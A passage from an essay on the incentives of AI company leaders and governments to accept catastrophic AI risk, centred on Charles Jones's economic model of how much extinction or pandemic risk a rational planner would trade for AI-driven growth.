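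The leaders have mixed interests in a general slowdown. It would reduce the growth that their investors are paying for, which makes the leaders' support for it more credible. But it would also protect companies that are already ahead, and talk of dangerous power makes their products sound impressive. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay, in which he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", partly as a positioning statement. He admitted that money makes restraint difficult, which is unusual for someone selling AI, but the admission also presents his company as the one that understands the problem.

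Saying that AI is risky is very different from asking for all developers, including one's own company, to be stopped. Anthropic moved towards making that request on 4 June 2026, when, according to Axios, it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A leader who made the request repeatedly, and supported a specific law to enforce it, would have a much better claim to be trapped by competition. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a competitor, Thinking Machines, suggested in his comment on the letter that companies could start designing mechanisms for a coordinated pause without waiting for the government.

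Accounts from former employees provide limited evidence about whether leaders knowingly accepted the risk. Former employees were among the sources for the Wall Street Journal's story about ChatGPT and biological weapons. If accurate, the story would be consistent with leaders going ahead without examining the danger closely enough, but it wouldn't show that they had seen an estimate of expected deaths and accepted it. Former employees may also have grievances, and current employees may have shares and careers to protect, so documents would be more convincing than either group's memories.

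### Political leaders

Politicians can also accept the risk by leaving companies free to take it. President Trump has refused to put "brakes" on AI. But after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, his administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as "industry gatekeeper." In June 2026, the administration restricted Fable 5, which was already on sale.

These positions can be reconciled because slowing the whole industry would be visible and would cost the country far more than suspending one company's product for a few weeks. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. If so, a 15% fall in the shares would cut US wealth by about 5%.

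In June officials believed they had a working example of a hacking problem, but they may never get such a clear warning before a biological attack. The order shows that the administration will impose a loss on an AI company when officials see an immediate threat, but leaves open whether it would do so based only on a test score and an estimate of probability.

Fear of China, like the stock market, pushes leaders toward accepting the risk. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Companies make the same argument about their rivals, but governments have no higher authority that can bind them.

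### How much risk a rational planner would accept

Some leaders might defend a dangerous release by saying that AI will make everyone so much richer and healthier that the risk is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out when that would be true. He imagined a planner who cares equally about everyone and must decide how long to run a powerful AI that could kill all of humanity.

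If the AI runs for T years, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c, while the probability that humanity survives falls:

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−δT)

The planner keeps the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, rises to g/δ, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones starts from a value of 6.

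If the AI produces growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. The planner should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their consumption instead of 6.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however much people consume.

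| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, a perfectly rational planner would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, and the planner wouldn't run the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. A disagreement between two experts over whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% could therefore determine whether the planner runs the AI for 40 years or not at all.

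Jones also considers a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

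When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the extinction risk the planner would accept, because a person who is already comfortable gains little from more wealth. But halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and the planner would accept about a 1 in 4 chance of extinction for that.

This matters for biology because the skills that could help an attacker are also the ones most likely to produce new medicines. A leader could reasonably use the model to justify developing those skills, but not to justify offering them to anonymous users without safeguards if vetted researchers can produce most of the medicines.

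The results are also very sensitive to the weight the planner puts on future people. In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 3, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%. Because the results vary so much, the model is useful for showing what a leader must believe to accept a given risk, but it can't settle what anyone should do.

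Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the danger falls. The planner in his model also counts every life equally, which a company's leader doesn't have to do. The model therefore describes what risk society might rationally accept, and it doesn't justify a leader taking the same gamble for a share of the profits.

### When the danger is a pandemic

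Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people consider extinction much worse, since it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On their view, society should be more willing to risk a pandemic than to risk extinction when the expected number of deaths is the same.

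When γ is 2 or 3, Jones's planner becomes cautious because enormous gains in wealth bring little extra wellbeing. A single model release offers a much smaller gain, so γ hardly matters and the calculation is simpler. The planner accepts the release if the permanent percentage rise in consumption is more than 6 times each person's added risk of death.

If one release permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1%, the planner would accept an added risk of death of up to 1 in 6,000 per person, or about 1.3 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. If a pandemic like COVID-19 kills 30 million people, that is equivalent to about a 4.4% chance of causing one. A leader who weighed the economic benefits and risks for everyone can therefore accept more than a million expected deaths without necessarily putting profit first.

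But the planner would also consider safeguards. Suppose a safeguard removed 90% of the added risk and gave up 5% of the benefit. The planner would want it whenever the unprotected release carried more than about a 0.25% chance of such a pandemic. Between 0.25% and 4.4%, the planner would prefer an unprotected release to none at all but would choose a protected release over both. A leader who skipped the safeguard in that range couldn't defend the decision by pointing to the benefits of AI, because the safeguard would preserve 95% of them.

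Fear of death restrains a leader much less when the danger is a pandemic than when it is extinction, which would kill the leader too. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 0.4% of the world's population, the leader's own added risk of dying is about 1 in 2.5 million, and probably lower for someone with a private doctor and a house in the country. Neal's point that founders don't want to die is much weaker here. But leaders have more reason to fear punishment, because courts, prosecutors and angry voters would still be there after a pandemic.

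Judith Chevalier (2025) argues in *Existential AI risk* that governments also have more reason to prevent a pandemic than to prevent extinction. A country that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects countries that pay nothing. She compares the danger from AI to the danger from asteroids, and estimates that US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of her $7.5 million benchmark.

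The United States did much more about COVID-19 once people were dying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones calculates that it gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Official values would justify giving up much more. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, about a third of annual GDP per person, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at $86,000. The 4% leaves out other costs, such as lost schooling, so the true gap was smaller. Still, these cases suggest that elected governments, which have no shares to sell, also spend less on preventing mass death than their own figures would justify, especially before anyone has died.
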